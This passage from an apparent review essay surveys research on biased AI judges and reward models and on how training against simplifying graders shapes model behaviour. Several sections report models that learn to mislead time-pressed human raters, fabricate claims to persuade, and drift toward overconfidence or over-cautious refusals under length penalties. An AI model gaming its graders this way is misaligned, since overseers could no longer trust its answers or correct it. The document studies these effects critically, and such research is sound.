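The main measure is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewriting. The table's last column gives the net loss of accuracy, which also counts wrong verdicts that become correct.

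| Judge | Reasoning model | Length | Assertiveness | Concreteness | All 12 biases | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 66.0% | 35.3% | 45.5% | 35.2% | 21.5 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | No | 13.0% | 9.0% | 1.4% | 12.4% | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 11.2% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 10.2% | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 22.5% | 11.6% | 10.0% | 11.8% | 4.9 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 30.5% | 10.3% | 5.6% | 12.3% | 4.5 |

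Zhou and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that strong reasoning helps to reduce bias. Kimi, which doesn't reason at length before answering, was less swayed by length, assertiveness and concreteness than DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were. It did worse overall mainly because it was more sensitive to the order of the answers. The models also differ in size, developer and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

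The main measure also overstates bias, because it has no baseline for random changes of verdict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from correct to wrong and 291 from wrong to correct. After the rewriting, it therefore had 93 fewer correct verdicts out of 4,504, a much smaller drop than one would expect from the headline figure of 10 per cent.

### What training passes on

Two of the reward models give better evidence on inheritance than the model judges do. Both are Skywork models based on the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and both score an answer without writing anything first, so they use about the same amount of computation. The newer one was trained on a larger and more carefully filtered set of preferences. Assertiveness overturned 21.6 per cent of the older model's correct verdicts and 6.3 per cent of the newer one's. Concreteness overturned 18.3 and 7.9 per cent,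 and length 22.2 and 15.5 per cent. Because these biases fell this much without additional computation, a shortage of computation can't be their only cause.

Training on preferences can also make a judge worse. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and tested them as judges before and after. The error rate rose from 14.3 to 20.6 per cent for a Mistral model and from 21.5 to 23.2 per cent for a Llama model. The researchers then added misleading features to the rejected answers in the data, so that these features no longer predicted which answer was preferred. Models trained on this version made slightly fewer errors (13.3 and 20.3 per cent) than the original models had before any of this training. But GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels, so any human bias in them came indirectly, through GPT-4, and the error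 rates include mistakes of every kind.

Model judges don't all favour longer answers, as they should if they simply copied raters' taste for length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared judges on pairs in which one answer had been padded. Two Gemini models and a Llama model favoured the longer answer, Claude slightly favoured the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five judges usually chose the longer one. Differences between developers' training would explain this pattern better than a limit common to all language models. Some developers may have trained their models to avoid padding, which would hide or reverse an inherited bias.

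The evidence therefore shows that training data shape judges' biases, but not how much of the bias began with human raters. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model on labels from hurried raters and another on labels for the same pairs from raters with enough time to check. If the first copy relied more on length and tone, it would have inherited the difference from its raters. None of these studies did this. Judges also can't have inherited every bias from people, since the judges mentioned earlier penalised hedged answers even when they had a reference answer, whereas people did not penalise them.

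### Judges that answer in one step

The typed decision model is a new and very cheap kind of judge. It takes a question with a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each one in a single pass, without writing any text. Most are language models adapted for this purpose. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared eight typed decision models with seven ordinary model judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026. The ordinary judges wrote a short explanation before the verdict.

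The researchers ran the same 12 tests on all 15 judges. They sent each original prompt twice and counted only verdict changes beyond those that repetition produced, which removes the problem of random changes in *JudgeBiasBench*. They called an effect a bias only if it clearly exceeded 5% of verdicts.

| Test | Decision models with a bias (of 8) | 2026 model judges with a bias (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
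| Order of the answers | 8 | 0 |
| A claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 5 | 0 |
| Famous model named as author of the worse answer | 3 | 0 |
| Padding added to the better answer | 3 | 5 |

The cheaper judges were more biased on several tests, but not on padding. The 2026 model judges marked good answers down for padding, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded it. Marking them down may not be a mistake, since padding makes an answer slower to read, but the prompt told every judge to ignore length. Emotional tone affected both kinds of judge. When the better answer was given an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 per cent.

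The most useful comparison is between Qwen3.8-27B, one of the ordinary judges, and two decision models adapted from it, Perplexity Decider and Clef. A claim about what most people preferred changed 6 in 100 of Qwen's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26 for Perplexity Decider and 27 for Clef. This fits the capacity prediction, because only Qwen could write an explanation. But the adaptation also changed the model's training and the form of the request, and Lukassen and colleagues say that their design can't separate these causes.

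In most tests, the misleading features overturned 30 per cent of the verdicts that decision models had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3 per cent of those given a probability above 0.9. This doesn't show whether the models used such cues sensibly, because a cue would mainly change close calls for both a rational grader and one with a fixed bias.

Among the 2026 model judges, price was a poor predictor of how often a judge changed its verdicts. Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest, changed an average of 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance across the tests. GPT-6.1 Sol cost more than eight times as much and changed 11.3.

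### Reasoning switched on and off

The easiest way to test the capacity prediction is to give one judge different amounts of computation. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, did this with three small Qwen3 models that can answer either immediately or after reasoning. In the length test, another model padded the worse answer. The largest judge, with four billion parameters, gave consistent verdicts 73.9 per cent of the time without reasoning and 83.5 per cent with it.

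The benefit of extra computation depended on the model and the type of computation. On the hardest conversations, reasoning raised the largest model's accuracy from 60 to 79 per cent, but it raised the smallest model's only from 45 to 47 per cent, still worse than guessing. For the largest model, reasoning roughly doubled the computation and raised average accuracy by 10.5 points. Giving it seven worked examples to read took about eight times the computation of the basic prompt but added only 4.5 points.

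These results fit the capacity prediction, but they don't refute the fixed-bias account, because a judge with better evidence about quality will change fewer verdicts even if it gives length just as much weight.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. In one test, the judges chose among ten answers to each factual question, and the researchers added a false claim of authority to a wrong answer. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge lost.

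| Subject | DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Llama 3.3 70B (ordinary) | Llama 70B trained on R1's output (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27 | 3 | 12 | 19 |
| Chemistry | 31 | 13 | 20 | 2 |
| History | 18 | 17 | 17 | 32 |
| Psychology | 12 | 12 | 6 | 26 |

The DeepSeek results look as the theory would suggest. A model can check a calculation by reasoning more, so extra reasoning protected the judge's accuracy in maths and chemistry. But a model can't work out a date it never learned, and extra reasoning made no difference in history and psychology. The Llama results don't fit this pattern, since the reasoning version lost more accuracy than the ordinary one in three of the four subjects. The measurements are also noisy. The reasoning version of Llama got 37 per cent of unaltered maths questions right in one experiment and 57 per cent in another.

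Reasoning did little to protect the judges from misleading claims when they were asked instead which answer people would prefer. On one dataset, a claim that most people favoured the worse answer cut the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from 73 to 37 per cent and that of DeepSeek-V3 from 70 to 25. Such comparisons often have no factual answer that more reasoning could establish.

Reasoning may also introduce new cues that sway judges. Wang and colleagues found that judges favoured the second answer more when the words "wait, let me think about it" appeared between the two. Reasoning models learn to write such phrases, often before a correction, so what follows one in their own text may well be more reliable. The phrase is no sign of reliability when someone else inserts it between two answers. But the effect isn't limited to reasoning models. In *JudgeBiasBench*, a similar phrase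 overturned 11.4 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's correct verdicts and 33.7 per cent of an ordinary Qwen2.5 model's.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) varied the length of reasoning more finely. The study gave seven models 30 managerial decisions, each in a neutral version and in one with an irrelevant influence, such as an arbitrary number. Kraishan requested up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning and recorded how many the models used. The requests often had little effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 tokens at the highest setting, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero.

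More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the influences. On a scale where the largest possible shift is one, reasoning models shifted 0.03 more than ordinary ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when the models were instructed to restate the numbers in the prompt before answering, the arbitrary number influenced them less in all five decisions that contained one. With only five decisions, this could still be due to chance (p = 0.057).

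The models in Kraishan's study had no answers to grade and no facts to look up, so they had little to check by reasoning. That may be why reasoning helped less than in the study by Jayarao and colleagues. Together, the experiments support a narrower version of the capacity prediction, in which extra computation makes a judge less dependent on cues when the judge uses it to work out something relevant to the verdict. BIRCH and the instruction to restate the numbers both direct computation to a particular step, while a larger budget doesn't specify how the model should use it.

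### A second task

Another way to test capacity is to give a model a second task at the same time, as psychologists do when they have people remember words while solving sums. Emura and Sugawara (2026) adapted this method for language models in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*. They used sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and asked who did what. A reader who follows the grammar will answer correctly that the cocktail blended the bartender, while one who relies on plausibility will answer that the bartender blended the cocktail.

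Each model answered under three conditions: reading the sentence alone, reading it with sums mixed in among the words and ignoring them, and reading the same mixture and also solving the sums. The second condition controls for the distraction of the added text. The researchers discarded trials in which the model got the sums wrong, so that a model couldn't do well by neglecting them.

GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini made more mistakes on implausible sentences when they also had to solve sums, and the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences widened. o3-mini and o4-mini still got nearly everything right. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, did worse when the prompt contained extra material, but having to solve the sums made no clear further difference. In a small comparison with 14 people, the gap grew from 2.5 points with the sentence alone to 6.4 points with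 a second task.

Emura and Sugawara designed their experiment to test whether limited resources change how models understand sentences, so it tests the theory more directly than the studies of judges do. Plausibility is a sensible cue, since most sentences describe likely events. But the result holds for only three of the seven models, and it isn't clear what the second task used up. Each model still had the same number of layers for every token. The sums may have taken up computation in those layers that the sentence needed, or the unusual instructions may simply have confused the model. Researchers could apply the same method to grading by having a judge compare two answers while keeping a running total, then checking whether it relied more on length.

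### A deadline in words only

Telling a human rater to hurry leaves less time for checking, whereas telling a model to hurry changes only its prompt. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used this difference in experiments on rules. In their examples, someone might break the wording of a rule but not its purpose, as when a blind man brings a guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs. Earlier research had found that people rely more on the wording when they must wait 15 seconds before answering than when they must answer within four seconds.

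The researchers told models either that they had four seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15 seconds. The models answered with a single number in both cases, so the instruction didn't give them any more or less computation. It didn't affect the answers of GPT-4o or a Llama model, but it did affect Gemini 1.5 Pro's. When someone had broken only the wording of a rule, Gemini judged the rule broken 70 per cent of the time if told to reflect and 54 per cent if told it had four seconds. In a second group of four newer and smaller models, the instruction affected all of their answers, two in the same direction as people's and two differently.

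A model can therefore look as if it's short of time when it isn't, perhaps because it has learned how people answer in a hurry. If an experimenter tells a model judge to hurry and it then relies more on length, that isn't evidence for the cost prediction. Promising the judge a bonus would be an equally poor test of the stakes prediction. To test either prediction, the experimenter has to change the computation itself or the rewards in training. In a further experiment, Nunes and colleagues changed the computation by setting the reasoning effort of five models to low, medium or high. Three of the models showed no detectable change in how they applied the rules.

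The developer pays for a judge's computation, so the theory may describe the developer's choice of judge better than the judge's own behaviour. In the comparison by Lukassen and colleagues, a typical 2026 model judge cost $1.50 per 1,000 verdicts and a typical decision model cost four cents. Median accuracies on realistic user questions were 76 and 71 per cent, respectively. The model judge therefore gave about 50 more correct verdicts per 1,000 for an extra $1.46, or roughly three cents for each additional correct verdict. A developer who would otherwise pay a rater a dollar or more per label should find that cheap. But the best decision model, Jev, scored 78 per cent at four cents per 1,000, so the developer might do better to choose a different cheap judge than to pay for more computation.

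## What happens when a model is trained against a simplifying grader

A rater may have good reason to favour longer answers, because among ordinary answers the longer one is often better. But training a model on raters' verdicts changes its answers. Features that are easy to notice also tend to be easy to produce. Once a model learns to produce such a feature whether or not the answer is good, the feature no longer indicates quality, and raters who rely on it to save effort make systematic errors.

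### How training uses up a cue

The grader in the earlier invented example goes by length because the longer answer is better in 60 pairs out of 100. Length works as a cue there because writers who know more tend to write more. A model in training can win this grader's approval by knowing more or by padding, and padding is much easier to learn. When padding decides which answer is longer, the longer one is better only half the time. If s is the share of such pairs, then

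validity of length = 0.6(1 − s) + 0.5s

| Pairs in which padding decides the length | Validity of length | Weight length deserves (log odds) | Value to the grader of going by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 52% | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.48 |

Guessing scores 0.50, so the habit is no better than guessing once padding decides four pairs in five. A grader who keeps it loses only ten correct verdicts in every hundred, but the developer can be misled much more badly. If the developer compares the trained model with the version from before training, and every new answer is longer than the old one, the grader will prefer the trained model in every pair, even if its answers are no better. The grader's mistakes still favour the longer answer, but that answer now always comes from the trained model.

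Validity can even fall below 50 per cent if the model pads most when it knows least. A reward model can't adjust to this, because developers normally keep it fixed while they train against it. Developers can collect new labels on the new answers, but this helps only if the raters have noticed that length no longer predicts quality.

Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of this kind in a study of rubrics, as summarised in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model on scores from a weak model judge, which graded answers against a list of criteria. A panel of stronger judges then checked the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited, and rejected 39 per cent of them early in training and 65 per cent by the end.

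### Raters with three minutes

The best-known experiment with people is now mainly of historical interest. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained small models on two tasks and asked people to judge the answers before and after training. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

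The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and gave them three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words), which take 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

For reading, the researchers trained one model against a general reward model, based on votes from Chatbot Arena, and another against a reward model built for the task. For programming, they based the reward on how people check programs. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers used passing the two easiest tests for a problem as the cue and rewarded any program that did so.

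| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. With the task-specific reward model, people's error rate in grading the reading task rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent. Careless graders would drift towards the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so a higher rate suggests that something misled them.

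Raters put in at least as much effort after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained models' wrong answers were harder to fault. Their arguments were more consistent, and their programs were less readable but passed the tests that people wrote. Wen and colleagues report that people who couldn't follow a program's logic had to rely on tests instead. Training had thus made the thorough check, following the logic, harder and the easier check, running tests, less informative. The prediction about effort implies that people would then rely on the easier check, though the researchers did not set out to test it.

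They also trained models on true correctness instead of imitations of human approval. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward was responsible, rather than training itself.

### A reward model without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reran part of the reading experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that both reward models for the reading task received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument. Without the passage, neither could determine whether an answer was right. The model in training received only about the first 480 tokens of the passage. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, GPT-4o judged that this excerpt lacked information needed to answer the question.

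The critics then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Training against the general reward model now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they removed the full passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the gain, but the newer model or its reasoning may explain why accuracy stopped falling.

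Chandna and colleagues found that the code truncated about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. They object that a developer would normally give a reward model the text it needs, so the original figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary training.

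The flaw is informative for a theory of simplifying graders because a reward model without the passage cannot check answers and can reward only how an argument sounds. When the reward model had the passage, it could reward correct answers, and the model trained against it became more accurate. The human results also remain relevant, because the raters did have the passage and still accepted many more wrong answers after the flawed training. These results show that people with too little time to check are vulnerable to a persuasive wrong answer, but they do not show how often ordinary training produces one.

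Later experiments found similar effects in other settings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent. It also increased all four kinds of misleading language the study tracked, including unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for shifting a receiver's beliefs. After 100 training steps against stubborn receivers, fabricated claims on one test rose from an average of about one per game to more than six.

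In that study, a model trained against a neutral receiver used false information at a rate of 0.73, compared with nearly 1.0 for one trained against a stubborn receiver. A grader who is harder to convince but no better at checking may therefore lead the model to fabricate more to get the same approval.

### What a length penalty changed

Developers who know that a reward model favours length can subtract points for it. Lamparth and colleagues asked what a model learns instead. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, against a Skywork reward model with eight billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers. The score of each was

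reward model's score − λ × (tokens ÷ 100)

The penalty strength λ was 0, 4 or 8, and the researchers ran each setting four times with different random seeds. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions and on trivia questions that required a written answer. For the trivia questions, the models also had to state the probability that their answers were right. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent intervals.

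| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| Free-form accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% (71–74) | 71% (67–74) | 65% (62–69) |

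The strongest penalty shortened answers by a sixth, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate on open questions, and the model's confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the harm and judged the penalty a success.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. On their account, the penalty shifted training pressure from length to confidence. Hedging adds words, and many reward models already score it lower. At λ = 8, the penalty subtracts another 0.8 points for a ten-token hedge, so dropping the hedge avoids both the lower score and the length penalty.

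The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that something went wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but falling accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 points and rising confidence for only four. The penalty may have in some other way damaged the model's ability to answer open questions. The researchers did not check whether the reward model gave higher scores to the trained model's more confident answers. They also used only one model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the wide interval for free-form accuracy at λ = 8 shows that the four runs differed considerably.

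A length penalty may shift the pressure to something other than confidence. Miao and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, applied a similar penalty to other models and found that the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals. *Automatically finding reward model biases* (2026) audited the same Skywork reward model and found ten features that it rewarded but a stronger judge model rated as worse, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words. A developer who penalises one feature may therefore struggle to predict which other feature will increase.

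### Why a fixed test set cannot detect it

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, for example by measuring whether the reward model still prefers the better answer in each pair. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score of this kind can show whether the correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere.

A simplified version of their proof, with different numbers, shows why. A reward model scores each answer as length + confidence + quality, all measured in standard deviations, and users care only about quality. A developer subtracts length, so the corrected score is confidence + quality.

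The effect of training a model on this score depends on which features already occur together in its answers. If the model's long answers tend to hedge, rewarding length also increases hedging. When the penalty for drifting from the starting model is set to one, training raises each feature by its own weight in the score, plus the weight of every other feature multiplied by the correlation between the two.

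Suppose a developer could train either of two models. In one, long answers tend to ramble, so length has a correlation of −0.5 with quality and none with confidence. In the other, long answers tend to hedge but also contain more content, so length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and 0.3 with quality. Confidence and quality are unrelated in both. The table shows how much training changes each feature.

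| Starting model | Score used in training | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers ramble | Original | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Long answers ramble | Corrected | −0.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Long answers hedge | Original | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Long answers hedge | Corrected | −0.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The correction lowers length by one standard deviation in both models. It raises quality without changing confidence in the model that rambles, but raises confidence and lowers quality in the model that hedges. The developer can't tell these cases apart using the fixed test set, because it contains the same answers with the same scores whichever model they plan to train. Adding more test answers doesn't help, and neither does knowing the true quality of each one. This result is stronger than the proof by Xu and colleagues, in which trusted grades could resolve the uncertainty.

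The developer can tell the two cases apart by training each model with and without the correction and examining the answers it then writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is enough if the developer measures the change in true quality and in every other feature that could mislead. But nobody has a complete list of such features, so the developer can confirm only that the pressure did not move to the features they measured.

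The theorem shows that a fixed test can miss the problem, but not how often it does. It also applies only when the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting model. If they come from that model, a developer who knows the strength of the drift penalty can estimate the result of training by giving more weight to the answers that training would make more common. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

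### Thirty published remedies

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases in preference training. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

| What the evidence shows | Number of remedies |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose in the trained model, but other features were not adequately tracked | 12 |
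| The remedy's effect on the trained model's quality is unknown | 13 |

Twelve of the 30 remedies improved the trained model by some measure of quality, but they lack a check on whether features such as confidence also grew. Length-controlled win rates adjust for length but don't show whether anything else has grown.

For two of the five remedies with a fall in quality, the evidence comes from the researchers' own tests. One, which Fein and Lamparth had helped to develop, lowered quality with one of five reward models and raised it with the other four. The other subtracts the score that an answer's length would predict. Across all the answers in one benchmark, this cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a model in training learns from competing answers to the same prompt, and within those sets all four of the newer reward models now gave higher scores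 to shorter answers. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whichever direction that had run.

### The rater's side of substitution

The length-penalty experiment resembles the substitution prediction, that raters who lose one cue turn to the next best, but here it was the trained model that changed, by giving different answers. The Skywork reward model stayed fixed, so it gave confidence the same weight before and after the penalty.

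The experiment does support one assumption behind the prediction, that cues overlap enough for pressure on one to affect others. It also suggests how the two kinds of substitution could add up. If developers gave raters answers of equal length and the raters then relied more on tone, a reward model fitted to their labels would give tone more weight, and training would favour a confident tone more strongly than it did in this experiment.

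Testing the prediction requires human raters. Researchers could recruit people who can't check the answers quickly and randomly assign them to compare either answers that differ in length or answers matched on length. In both groups, the researchers would randomly choose which answer sounds confident, keeping the claims the same. They would then measure how much tone changes the odds that a rater chooses an answer.

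The earlier invented numbers give a rough prediction. With v at 1 and both cues available, about 18 raters in 100 would go by tone alone. With length matched, about 39 would, so tone should have roughly twice as much influence. On the fixed-bias account, tone's effect on the log odds should be the same whether or not length is matched. The same is true if raters add up the evidence from every cue, as an ideal grader would when the cues are independent. An increase when length is matched would therefore favour the idea that raters represent only a few cues at a time.

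Researchers could then fit a reward model to each group's labels and train a copy of the same language model against each reward model. If matching the answers on length makes raters rely more on tone, the copy trained on the second group's labels should come to sound more confident without becoming more accurate.

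## Correcting labels with a model of the grader's attention

A length penalty changes the score after a reward model has learned from mistaken labels. A developer could instead change the formula that turns labels into rewards so that it accounts for what raters may have overlooked.

### Three formulas for the same votes

Suppose 70 out of 100 raters choose answer B in the Swiss example, although A is better by 2 on the reward scale. The standard formula, with β set to 1 for every label, predicts 88 votes for A. A program that fits this formula to the actual votes ranks B higher.

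Some methods give each rater a separate β. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates these βs together with the rewards, without an answer key. In that paper, β ranges from 1 for an ideal rater to −1 for one who tends to pick the worse item, with 0 for one who answers at random. This helps against careless or malicious raters but not against a rater who judges by length. That rater is right in 60 pairs out of 100, so their β is small but positive, and their vote for B still counts in B's favour.

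Other methods vary β, or a similar weight, from pair to pair. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives a comparison more weight when reliable annotators agree on it. But raters who all take the same shortcut will also agree, so this method could wrongly give their labels more weight.

A third formula allows for different construals:

P(A over B) = Σ_c P(c) × logistic(β(r_c(A) − r_c(B)))

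Here P(c) is the probability that a rater uses construal c, and r_c is the reward as it appears under that construal. Suppose raters who consider correctness see A as better by 2, while those who consider only length see B as better by 2. If 24 per cent of raters consider correctness, the formula predicts 0.24 × 88 + 0.76 × 12, or about 30 votes out of 100 for A.

| Formula | Votes for A if A is better by 2 | Gap that fits 30 votes for A |
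|---|---|---|
| β = 1 for every label | 88 | B better by 0.85 |
| β = 0.1 for this pair | 55 | B better by 8.5 |
| Mixture, 24% consider correctness | 30 | A better by 2 |

A low β treats the raters' errors as noise with no direction. On its own, it makes the fitted gap larger. It helps only because the program must also fit many other labels, and the labels for this pair now affect the rewards about a tenth as much, though they still favor B. The mixture gives the error a direction, so the same 30 votes are compatible with A being better.

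No published study appears to fit this mixture over construals to graders of language model answers, but similar formulas exist. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) average the logistic formula over raters' hidden states, such as stress, instead of construals. They propose tests but fit no data. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, did fit a mixture to crowd workers' comparisons. In their model, a worker judges by quality with some probability and otherwise responds to irrelevant features, such as which item is on the left. It produced more accurate rankings than earlier methods. However, the researchers had to know beforehand that the features were irrelevant, and an answer's length is sometimes relevant to its quality.

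The mixture also differs from the fixed-bias account, which would explain the votes with a fixed bonus for length. A bonus of 2.85 for B would produce the same 30 votes for A. Now suppose B's error were no easier to notice but much more serious, so that A was better by 6. With the bonus, 96 raters in a hundred would choose A, but with the mixture only about 33 would, because the other raters never consider the error. An experimenter could test this by planting errors that are equally hard to find but differ in seriousness.

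### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter and colleagues set β separately for each label:

β_new = logistic(k(θ − D_f))

D_f is a language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. A label gets a weight of one half when D_f equals θ, and k controls how sharply the weight falls around that point. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, the weight is about 0.95 when D_f is 0.2 and about 0.05 when D_f is 0.8. On their larger dataset, the researchers used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, so the weight falls from about 0.95 to 0.05 as D_f rises from 0.3 to 0.5. This comes close to simply discarding labels with a high D_f.

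The method works because the weight, β, depends on which answer the rater chose. Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With β at 1 for all four labels, the best fit puts the biased answer ahead by 1.1. Any other positive β shared by all four labels changes the size of that lead, but the biased answer stays ahead. With β at 0.05 for the three biased labels and 0.95 for the correct one, the correct answer is ahead by about 2.5. In the researchers' experiment, when the weight depended only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, the trained model was right 9.4 per cent of the time, about the same as with ordinary training (9.9 per cent). When the weight depended on the chosen answer, the model was right 54.6 per cent of the time.

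The calculation also shows that β_new is better understood as a weight on evidence than as a description of how raters choose. At the fitted gap of 2.5, the formula gives a 92 per cent chance of choosing the correct answer and a 47 per cent chance of choosing the biased one, which add up to more than 100 per cent.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases such as the gambler's fallacy. The BRU dataset has 205 questions on eight biases, and the CogBias dataset has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases. They reduced each question to one correct and one biased answer and simulated the labels, usually with three votes for the biased answer for each vote for the correct one. They fitted a reward model and used it to train a small Mistral model. Before training, the Mistral model chose the correct answer to 42.4 per cent of the CogBias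 test questions.

| Biased labels per correct label (CogBias) | Correct after training with β = 1 | Correct after training with β_new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The model scored 49.2 per cent on BRU after training with β_new, about 10 per cent after training with a fixed β, and about 41 per cent before training. The improvement over the untrained model could be due to chance, because the test had only 21 questions. Training on CogBias with β_new did not significantly lower the model's score on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness.

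These are large effects, but no real raters took part, and the trained model only had to answer A or B. The detector that supplies D_f is also a model judge. On CogBias it was a small Mistral model that picked the more biased answer in 82 per cent of pairs, after the researchers had used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse scores that it consistently got backwards. The benefit depended heavily on the detector's accuracy. Compared with ordinary training, the trained model's accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the detector caught more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most one point for the four where the detector was right less than 55 per cent of the time.

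Since every pair contained one biased and one correct answer, a good detector could identify the correct answer without any raters. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β. A comparison with a model trained on the detector's choices alone would show whether the raters' labels contributed anything.

The Swiss pair would be harder for a detector. It would have to check the year or detect that length and layout had swayed the rater. Many model judges are swayed by the same features, so the detector might treat the labels that need correcting as fully reliable.

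### Working out what the grader believed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. It uses the example of an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball, but people thought it had grasped the ball and approved. A developer who knows what they believed can still infer from their approval that they want the ball grasped.

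In their model, an evaluator scores something by multiplying the believed strength of each feature they care about by that feature's value, then adding the results. The true worth is the same sum calculated with the actual strengths. The example below applies this to the Swiss pair, using invented values.

| Feature | Value to the rater | Answer A | Answer B as the rater sees it | Answer B in fact |
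|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct year | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Useful background | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The rater prefers B by 5 to 4, but a developer who knows the rater's beliefs and values can work out that A is better by 4 to 1.

The developer could not infer those values from a preference label alone. The rater believes both answers give the correct year, so the value of a correct year cancels out of the comparison, and the choice shows only that the rater likes background. Lang and Forré call what remains undetermined the ambiguity of a belief model, and they call a model with no ambiguity complete. Collecting feedback on a wide enough range of cases can remove the ambiguity. Here the developer would need pairs in which the rater believes one answer is right and the other wrong.

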